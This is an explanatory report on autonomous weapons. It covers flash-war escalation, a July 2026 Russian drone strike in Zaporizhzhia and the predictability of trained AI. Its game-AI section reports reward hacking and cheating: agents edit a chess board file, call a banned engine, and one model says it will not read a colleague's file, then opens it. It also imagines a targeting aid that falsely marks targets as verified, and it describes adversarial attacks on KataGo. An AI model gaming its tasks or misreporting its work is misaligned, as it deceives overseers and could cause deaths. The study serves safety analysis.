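| 6 | B | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | A | 8 | 14 |
| 12 | B | 16 | 30 |
| 15 | A | 32 | 62 |
| 18 | B | 64 | 126 |
| 21 | A | 58 (its last) | 184 |
| 24 | B | 16 (its last) | 200 |

Both sides' launchers are empty 39 seconds before the first missile lands. B's system made no mistake, since every missile it responded to was real.

The exchange grows if the two sides' settings, the number of missiles each fires per missile detected, multiply to more than one, and dies out if they multiply to less than one. Here both settings are two, so the number of missiles quadruples with every full exchange. If B had fired only one missile for every four it detected, it would not have fired back at A's first two.

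Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example of such a loop from 2011, when two sellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program priced the book slightly below its rival and the other priced it about 27% above, so together they raised the price by roughly a quarter each round, which neither rule would have done alone. Armed forces keep the equivalent settings secret, so a commander cannot calculate their combined effect in advance. Altmann and Sauer conclude that neither side could test or train for these interactions beforehand.

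But the example depends on the strong assumption that both sides let software strike back at the enemy's launchers. A defensive gun such as Phalanx fires at the incoming missile, which gives the other side's software much less to respond to. Altmann and Sauer point out that some systems can already target the source of incoming fire automatically. They also limit their argument to opponents who both have autonomous weapons.

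### What an exchange has and enemies lack

A stock exchange can stop all trading on its own system at once, and its members have accepted common rules. It can also cancel trades afterwards, as the exchanges did with more than 20,000 after the flash crash, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that such safeguards work because traders are subject to a higher authority, and that states are not.

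Stock exchanges can also keep adjusting their safeguards because small crashes happen so often. Armed forces would have to learn from very few clashes, probably with incomplete records of what the enemy's software did.

In these respects war looks more dangerous than trading, but most weapons take much longer to arrive than an electronic order. In the example, the flight time does not slow the escalation, because each side responds to launches rather than impacts. It does leave up to a minute to abort the missiles if they accept commands in flight. However, each side can abort only its own missiles, and A's commander would have to do so while B's were still on their way.

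A rule to fire back only after a hit would have prevented the exchange, since the imaginary missile would never have landed. But the rule lets the enemy strike first, which a commander who expects to lose the launchers may not accept. Flight time also offers little protection against cyberattacks, jamming or lasers, or between swarms at close range. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, named cyber and electronic warfare as areas where the United States would delegate authority to machines. According to Altmann and Sauer, he added that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider its limits elsewhere.

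Ammunition limits the damage, but in the example it ends the exchange only after 200 missiles. Rules of engagement can end it much sooner. If each side's software may fire eight missiles before a person has to approve any more, the automatic exchange stops after 16. If only A adopts this limit, it stops after 24, because B's software has nothing left to respond to.

Unlike in the market, one side can break the loop without a referee or the enemy's consent. Doing so is dangerous, because A would have fired 8 missiles and would have 16 coming towards it. The limit is therefore easiest to justify when a false alarm seems more likely than a real attack, and hardest to keep in a crisis, when commanders expect an attack at any moment.

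### How likely is a flash war?

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that governments would be so careless. Writing mainly about nuclear weapons, Horowitz argues that militaries want their systems to work, test them strictly and like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons. Leaders also avoid limiting their own options in a conflict. Faster detection might even give people more time to think before they respond.

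These are good reasons to expect caution, but testing is a weaker safeguard here than Horowitz's argument suggests, because a military can test its own software thoroughly and still not know how the enemy's software will react to it. Horowitz also accepts that there is too little evidence to settle the question, and that people tend to trust a new technology too much in its early years.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) is more sceptical, joking that war "at machine speed" is ten years away and always will be. Lindsay observes that over the past half-century armed forces have come to depend more on information systems, while their coordination problems and their frustration in long wars have grown. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so the argument now rests mostly on how slowly military organisations work. That slowness may not prevent a fast interaction between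 two rival weapons that are already in place and switched to automatic.

The most direct test is a war game that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published in 2020. Sauer recounts that simulated forces went on "full auto" to signal resolve, and in one case this led to unintended escalation when the systems used force in a situation that people had not anticipated.

One episode in one war game cannot show how often this would happen, particularly since war games depend on assumptions about how the simulated machines behave. But it adds a motive that is missing from the comparison with trading. Horowitz expects leaders to preserve their freedom to decide, but in this game automatic mode served as a threat, and such a threat is more convincing when the other side believes that people can no longer hold the weapons back.

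### Hotlines, pauses and limits

American and Soviet early-warning systems produced false alarms during the Cold War, but people had time to check them. Altmann and Sauer put the flight time of most ballistic missiles at 10 to 30 minutes, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 a hotline connected Moscow and Washington. In the 24-second example, a hotline could not prevent the launches, but it could still help the two governments recall missiles in flight or explain the false alarm before people ordered a second round.

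The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes circuit breakers for military AI, modelled on those that pause trading in individual shares. A state can build these into its own forces, like the eight-missile limit. A pause that binds both sides would need an agreement, and each side would have to trust that the other's weapons had stopped.

Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading military powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to exclude certain targets, such as nuclear weapons. They think such an agreement is unlikely because states would have to give up too much military capability, and they prefer a treaty that bans autonomous weapons altogether. To check compliance, they suggest that weapons carry secure recorders that store the data passing between operator and machine. Investigators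 could use these records to examine a suspected violation, but only after the attack.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would give states a forum for sharing information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. The forum could make an accident less likely to lead to a wider conflict, though it would not stop an exchange that lasts seconds. The agreement would require much less of states than a ban or a limit on swarms, and Horowitz suggests that the United States and China could build it on their existing talks about incidents at sea.

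## The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026

Individual autonomous weapons have reportedly killed people after choosing a target by themselves, though nobody has reported a flash war between such weapons. The best-documented killing of this kind is a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times described the attack on 24 August, relying on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators.

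### The attack on the gas station

The drone was a Molniya, a small plane made of plywood and simple parts that flies into its target and explodes. Russia launches up to ten a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). The standard version needs an operator to steer it by radio.

On 6 July the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Its operators had sent it to a particular gas station, where onboard software was supposed to choose the exact point to hit. On its approach it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman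 Karpii, 48.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, told the newspaper that machines "are making decisions to strike."

Russian officials do not seem to have responded publicly. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), a detailed summary of the newspaper's report, includes no comment from them. Five days before the attack, Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) had presented a Molniya without a control antenna as a success of the Russian defence industry. Although Life.ru receives money from a Russian ministry, its article is weak confirmation because it took the story from Serhii Beskrestnov, an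 adviser to Ukraine's defence minister.

### What the wreckage can prove

Investigators examined the remains of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Their findings support some conclusions better than others.

| Finding | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, no radio signals | Nobody was steering by radio | Whether the drone chose a target or only followed a route |
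| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | The drone could analyse images in flight | The purpose of the analysis |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could keep to its course by camera | Whether it also chose targets |
| Code specifying types of object | Someone had trained the software to recognise and attack them | Which object it had picked on 6 July, if any |

The first three findings would also fit a much older kind of weapon. In the 1980s, Tomahawk cruise missiles already compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out, but they did so to navigate to targets that people had picked. The claim that the Molniya selects targets therefore rests mainly on the code. Ukrainian experts could read the code because the computer was not encrypted, but they have described it to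 reporters without publishing it.

It is also slightly unclear which computer they read. Meduza describes it as the one from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tom's Hardware mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other wrecks, each containing an Nvidia module, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. This identifies the hardware but does not show what the software did. Nvidia denied selling the modules in Russia and said it could not track resales.

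ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* says only that the drone "probably" picked propane tanks, which its software could recognise. There is strong evidence that the drone flew without an operator and fairly good evidence that it could choose a target. The claim that it had already chosen one when it hit the wall is an inference from how the system is believed to work.

### The last human decision

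The launch crew chose the gas station. Whoever trained the software had probably already chosen propane tanks as the target, though Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators programmed the drone to destroy the tanks. On either account, the last human decision specified a place and a type of object.

The crew was under no obvious time pressure because the gas station was a fixed target. They could have studied the site for days, but they could not know who would be nearby when the drone arrived. The drone had no radio link, so after launch they could neither check who was there nor call it back.

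The Molniya has a declared range of up to 40 kilometres. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres per hour, a flight of that length takes roughly 24 minutes, long enough for an empty forecourt to fill with people. An operator with a working link could abort during nearly all of that time, but the crew of the autonomous version cannot abort after launch.

But an operator might not have saved anyone. People had picked the site, and the software's choice within it was a matter of metres. The three civilians died because the drone failed to clear a building, a flying error that would have been just as deadly if a person had selected the tanks. A pilot watching the camera might have steered around the wall. But human control protects civilians only when the people exercising it want to protect them, and this crew had already been willing to send explosives to a gas station next to an apartment building,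 so a pilot might also have seen the people and carried on.

### How jamming removes the operator

A jammer sends stronger signals on the frequencies that a drone and its operator use, drowning out the video and commands passing between them. The drone's transmissions also help defenders detect it. Jamming equipment is cheap, so defenders can disable many drones without firing an expensive interceptor at each.

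The interference is usually worst near the target, because defenders put their jammers there. If a jammer covers the last 3 kilometres of the Molniya's flight and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres per hour, the operator loses the picture 108 seconds before impact, just when people on the ground would be coming into view. An attacker who expects this gains little from the link, and removing the link also makes the drone harder to detect.

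Armed forces get around jamming in several ways, which leave people with different amounts of control. In one common method, an operator picks the target on a screen and the drone locks on to it, so it can finish the attack even if its signal is jammed. Meduza reports that until now both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only for this last stretch. Another method uses an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone and carries video and commands without radio. The operator can control the drone and abort the attack for as long as the fibre holds. Beskrestnov says Russia is already testing a fibre-optic Molniya.

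Jamming therefore explains why both sides want to remove the radio link, but not fully why a machine should choose the target. A drone without a link could fly to a fixed point, like the GPS-guided bombs in the F-16 example. Onboard recognition adds accuracy, which matters because a small warhead does much more damage if it hits a propane tank than if it lands elsewhere on the forecourt. A cheap drone that navigates by camera may not be accurate enough to hit the tank from coordinates alone. The hardware is not a major obstacle. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small add-on modules, with chips and sometimes cameras, that give ordinary drones target recognition and navigation.

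Removing the link also means that jamming no longer protects people at the target, so defenders mostly have to shoot the drones down. Three days after the deaths at the gas station, Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian crews had brought down an AI-equipped Molniya over Zaporizhzhia for the first time, using small interceptor drones. Defenders may also try to fool the software with dummy targets, a countermeasure that LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses. Decoys are possible because the software relies on appearances, which could also lead a drone to a harmless object that looks like a target.

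### The test near Bakhmut and the trials in Crimea

Ukraine may have used a less restricted weapon two years earlier. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said that in 2024 ten quadcopters had attacked Russian forces near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". According to the summary in SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, the drones flew several kilometres to a designated area, then switched to the autonomous mode and searched for targets.

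The operators had no connection to the drones and saw no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of the drone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones later inspected the area, and the people who sent them concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The evidence for this case is much thinner than for Zaporizhzhia. It comes from one man with a commercial interest in drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes. But Kokhanovskyy admitted to breaking Ukraine's ban on drones autonomously targeting people in the final stage of an attack. That makes his account somewhat more believable, though a maker of such drones might also like the publicity.

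If the account is true, the drones near Bakhmut had far more freedom than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because they searched a whole area for people and vehicles. Nobody could see whether a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender, and the law of armed conflict forbids attacking soldiers in either condition. The later inspection could show how many bodies there were, but hardly what those people had been doing when a drone found them.

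Kokhanovskyy described the attack as a one-off test. One academic told New Scientist that the lack of a repeat suggested keeping people in the loop works better militarily. That may be right, since using ten drones for a couple of soldiers and a truck seems a poor result. But the ban would also explain why nobody repeated the test, and other officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

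Ukraine has since gone further in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times, in an interview published on 31 July 2026, that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems there that select targets independently. No one had reported any deaths from these trials by late August. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* describes his broader view. Both sides are therefore experimenting with AI that selects targets independently, although Ukraine's official position, according to Small Wars Journal, is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Testing such weapons is not quite the same as fielding them, but a drone being tested can still harm people.

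An earlier claim came from a United Nations panel of experts, which wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before and could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets there or killed anyone while doing so, and the manufacturer disputed the claim. This is one reason to treat every "first" in this field with caution. Bondar's statement about Zaporizhzhia is easier to defend because it covers only civilians and only Russian drones.

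### Did the commander control the attack?

One view is that a commander can control a weapon without watching it, by limiting in advance where it operates, for how long, and what types of target it can attack. Artillery crews often fire at places they cannot see, and their commanders still answer for the result. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, has long made the related argument that people who deploy an autonomous weapon remain responsible for it, including for the precautions the law requires before an attack.

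The opposing view is that nobody verified this target. Sari's argument about the duty to verify targets applies directly if the software had not yet selected one at launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that human control becomes an illusion once a drone flies without a link, because people can no longer tell what it sees or attacks, even afterwards.

The definition that the UN experts adopted in September 2026 excludes weapons whose users have already picked the target, so the drone could fall inside or outside it depending on what counts as the target. If the target was the gas station, people identified it before launch, and the drone resembles a guided missile that picks its aim point on a ship. If the target was a particular propane tank, the software selected it.

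The first view of control seems stronger in the Zaporizhzhia case. The crew could have checked whether the gas station was a lawful target and what an explosion there might do to the neighbours, and an extra look at the tanks would have added little. Whether the crew made those checks is a separate question, because a commander can control an attack and still conduct it unlawfully.

The limits were much less effective near Bakhmut. Drawing a boundary and setting a rule to kill everything inside it would be enough only if the people who drew the boundary knew that everyone inside was a lawful target and would remain one until the drones arrived. The larger the area and the longer the search, the harder this is to know.

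### Limits that work without a link

The simplest protection in a drone that nobody can call back is a limit on how long it can operate. This would help near Bakhmut, where a shorter search gives civilians less time to wander into the area. It would not have protected the people in Zaporizhzhia, because that drone was on its way to its planned destination.

An area limit might have helped the civilians. In an invented example, the warhead can arm only within 30 metres of the tanks, and the apartment wall is 60 metres away from them. If the drone's position is accurate to within 20 metres, it will calculate at the wall that it is at least 40 metres from the tanks and keep the warhead unarmed. If its position can be wrong by 40 metres, it may calculate that it is only 20 metres from the tanks and arm the warhead at the wall. An area limit therefore depends on the drone's navigation. A falling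 drone can injure people even with its warhead unarmed, but this one would probably have killed fewer.

Weapons can also destroy or deactivate themselves if they fail to explode, as a protocol to the CCW already requires of anti-personnel mines that armed forces scatter from a distance. The AI-equipped Molniya appears to do the reverse. Beskrestnov said that the one shot down in July had a separate circuit that sets off an explosion when someone opens the top cover. The circuit is meant to keep investigators out, but if a drone landed intact in a city, it would be just as dangerous to a passer-by who opened it.

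A more ambitious safeguard is software that aborts an attack when people are present. This is technically plausible, since a drone can be trained to recognise people with the same methods used to train it to recognise propane tanks. Its camera may still miss people under a roof or behind a wall, and recognition may be less accurate in conditions that differ from those in training. In Zaporizhzhia, the software would have had to check for people along the whole approach, because the drone exploded before it reached the station. The drone would also need somewhere safe to go after aborting, which is hard to find in a city.

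The attacker also has to want such a safeguard. An enemy who learns of it can protect a fuel depot by keeping people nearby. The drones near Bakhmut could not have used it, because people were their targets.

### The problem of criminal intent

Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators in Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim", and asks who intended the three deaths. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Being aware of a risk is generally not enough. A commander could therefore admit to launching the drone but deny having foreseen that it would hit an apartment building.

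The gap is real, but autonomy is only part of it, because a crew whose ordinary missile goes off course can make the same defence. A prosecutor could also begin with the gas station, which people chose, rather than with the wall. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is itself a crime. If the station served no military purpose and they knew that, the software's later choice of a tank would not excuse them. Too little is publicly known about the station, or about what the crew knew, to say whether such a case could succeed.

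Intent is much harder to prove when a weapon searches a wide area, since nobody chose the particular place or person. It may also be unclear whom to charge. Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as possibly responsible. A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack without anyone proving a soldier's intent, but that leads to claims between governments and puts nobody on trial. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would also make the companies that build such systems liable. For the Molniya, liability would fall more naturally on whoever trained the software than on Nvidia, whose module is a general-purpose product for robots.

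Prosecutors also need evidence. According to Small Wars Journal, drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia was unusually informative because its computer was not encrypted. Investigators may have learned more from it than from the remains of a piloted drone, whose operator keeps the video on the other side of the front. Still, the code and terrain images show only what the drone could do, and investigators would need a recording from the flight to know what the camera saw before the drone hit the wall. Russia could make even the code and images unreadable by encrypting the computer in the next version.

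## Game-playing AI that behaved in ways its makers did not foresee

The crew that launched the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia relied on trained software that nobody could watch in flight. How well people can predict such software is easier to study in games, because the rules are exact and researchers can replay every move. Many game-playing programs learn by reinforcement learning. The program, usually called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it.

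Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI surprising the people who built it. The surprises are of several kinds. Some agents pursue an objective that their designers stated badly. Others find a good strategy that no person expected, or have a weakness that appears only when an opponent looks for it. The collection cannot be used to estimate how often surprises happen, because researchers remember the striking cases.

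### Points instead of a finished race

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. The developers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

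Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. The last human decision was to use the score as the reward. The people who made that decision were under no time pressure and knew what the game was about.

Google DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain a known remedy. Points awarded along the way can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". The boat would then earn points for getting closer to the finish and lose the same number for moving away, so a full circle would earn nothing. OpenAI suggested that very little human feedback might also have been enough. Both remedies are easy to apply once someone has seen the boat going in circles.

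Blanchard and colleagues list poorly specified reward functions among the hazards of autonomous weapons. In an invented example, a simulator gives a drone one point for each vehicle it hits. Burnt-out wrecks count as vehicles but don't move or shoot back, so the drone learns to attack them. Its score rises, and developers who look only at the score think it is improving. This fault would waste ammunition. It would be worse if the simulator contained no civilians, because the score would not discourage attacks that kill them.

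### Reasoning models that tampered with the board

Reasoning models are language models trained, partly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In early 2025 researchers had several of them play against a strong chess program. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) relays the finding that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, and its opponent resigned.

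A simpler experiment, *Winning at All Cost* (2025), produced similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the board to give itself a winning line, and some models proposed changing the code so that a full board counted as a win for them. Some of these runs are labelled "creative" and "evil", which suggests that the instructions encouraged mischief.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent agents in September 2026. In the board-game part, each agent played chess or Go against another model from a favourable position, and could come across the address of a game engine in a configuration file. Any call to the engine counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never called it, while Grok 4.7 called it in every game.

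The wording of the task strongly affected how often the agents cheated. Phan and colleagues also repeated another researcher's chess test, in which the instructions asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When they replaced that one sentence with a request that the agent show its chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, across 20 games each.

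This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that some of the cheating was a response to an impossible task. But it also means that a sentence its author may have thought harmless determined how the agent behaved. Explicit prohibitions helped more with some models than with others. Adding "Don't cheat!" cut GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate across all ten kinds of task from 47% to 3%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75% to 59%.

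Reading a model's reasoning is also an unreliable safeguard. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step, so a supervisor reading along would have felt reassured just before the violation.

On matched tasks, newer agents found more of the planted shortcuts than the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used more of those they found. However, Claude Opus 5.5 used shortcuts at an overall rate of only 11%, so a capable model does not necessarily have a high rate.

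The danger is greater in decision-support systems with wide access to a military network than in a small drone that recognises tanks, which has no file to edit. If an officer tells such a system to produce ten verified targets by morning and it can find evidence for only seven, it could satisfy the instruction as written by marking three more as verified. The people who approve the list might have no reason to doubt it.

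### Hide-and-seek in a faulty world

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Each team had one to three agents. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of the steps.

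After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. The hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage.

By 380 million games, however, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and riding it to the shelter. This "box surfing" was possible because the simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, and any box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything. Agents also exploited other small errors in the simulated physics.

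The seekers did find the hiders, so box surfing is a less clear case of specification gaming than the boat. It exploited a flaw in the simulated world, and it worked because the agents never left that world. But a weapon trained in a simulator will be used in the real world. If a drone learns to fly between two buildings through a gap that exists only in the simulation, it will hit a wall the first time it tries this in a real street.

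The agents played about 270 million games between starting to lock the ramps and starting to surf, so a review during that period could have missed the surfing entirely. An agent stops developing when its training stops, but any retraining can bring new behaviour, so a test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, played the South Korean professional Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to use that move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move turned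 out to be brilliant and helped AlphaGo win the game.

Go players have since adopted the idea. They also study the opening patterns of AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the patterns people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own.

Move 37 shows that a machine can be hard to supervise even when nothing goes wrong. A Go expert with ten seconds to approve or veto the move would probably have vetoed it. In a military version, four missiles approach a town, and the defence system ignores the nearest and fires at one farther away, because it has calculated that the nearest will land in an empty field. An operator with 3.4 seconds per missile, as in the earlier time-budget example, has to decide whether the system has calculated correctly or malfunctioned.

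Overriding the system could lead to deaths if its calculation was right. But if operators learn to accept surprising choices because some prove right, they will also accept the mistaken ones, much as the Patriot crew accepted the missile symbol that their system had assigned to a Tornado. Showing operators a confidence score may not help, because a later Go program was extremely confident in positions it was about to lose.

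### The hidden weakness of a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The researchers trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could query KataGo's neural network about any position but could not see the network's internal settings. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

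The attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. People can easily see the danger and avoid it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture.

KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, but this only partly protected it from the attacking program. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet the attacking program won more than 95% of games. At 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacking program still won 72% of 50 games.

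The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from its games and then used it without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people later beat several leading Go programs in the same way. The attacking program adapted much less well to other opponents, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training.

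The military equivalent would be an object or pattern that makes recognition software fail. A camouflage net might make the software classify a missile launcher as a haystack, so the attacker would miss a target. A pattern that made it classify a bus as a launcher would be far worse. An enemy could search for such patterns without reading the software's code, by showing a captured drone many images and recording its outputs, roughly as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

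### Can people understand the fault?

In a 2020 report for UNIDIR, Arthur Holland Michel discusses predictability together with understandability, which is how well people can grasp why a system does what it does. KataGo shows why both matter. Before the attack, its long record of excellent play gave people no reason to predict that it would lose a ring of stones. Afterwards, they could predict the failure quite well but still could not fully explain it.

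Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar up to the network's 25th layer and clearly different in a few places in the 26th. The comparison showed roughly where the problem was but did not lead to a fix.

KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness came from its convolutional neural network, which builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. The network might have learned a local way to judge whether a group of stones is safe, which fails for large groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by building a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board more directly. It had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is the training method,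 in which a program plays only against itself and may never meet an opponent that tries such a strategy.

A military investigator could face a similar problem after an accident. Knowing that a weapon fails when vehicles park in a circle would help commanders avoid that arrangement, but without knowing the cause, they could not say which other arrangements would produce the same failure.

### Attempts at a defence

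KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the attack already under way. Within months the original attacking program was rarely winning, and it lost every game in one set of 50. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

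Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other was the vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
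| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the work, reports that the attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took little computing power.

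But the new attackers also needed little computing power. The one that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat. Another attack, which did not use a ring, tricked the December 2023 version into giving away two stones for no good reason. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited the attacks on KataGo as evidence that programs trained in this way have imperfections.

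Go should be one of the easier places to fix such a problem, because the programs are far better than people, each side has a limited choice of moves, and Tseng and colleagues could state exactly what they were defending against. They expect such problems to be harder to fix in open-ended, real-world uses.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability *p* each time it is used, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is:

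**(1 − p)ⁿ**

Testers who see a clean record can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 uses would result in about 30 attacks on the wrong target.

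| True failure rate | Chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure | Expected failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | less than 0.01% | 100 |

The test usually catches a weapon that fails once in 100 uses but often passes one that fails once in 1,000. To show that a weapon errs on average no more than once in 10,000 uses, testers would need 30,000 trials without a failure. For a rate of one in 20,000, roughly that of Patriot's wrongful shootdowns per sortie in 2003, they would need 60,000. Live trials on that scale would be extremely expensive, and the reliability of simulated trials depends on how accurate the simulator is.

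Even these figures assume that the trials are independent. If testers use the same ten vehicles 100 times each, and failures depend mainly on what a vehicle looks like, the 1,000 trials provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones. With ten independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

The calculation also assumes no distribution shift, meaning that the weapon will meet the same conditions in use as in testing. Suppose that all 1,000 trials took place in clear weather, a tenth of the 10,000 uses take place in fog, and the weapon picks the wrong target in one foggy use out of 20. That adds 50 wrong attacks that no one could have predicted from the trials. A good record in one setting can reveal little about behavior in another. In CheatBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated in every one of its creative-writing tasks.

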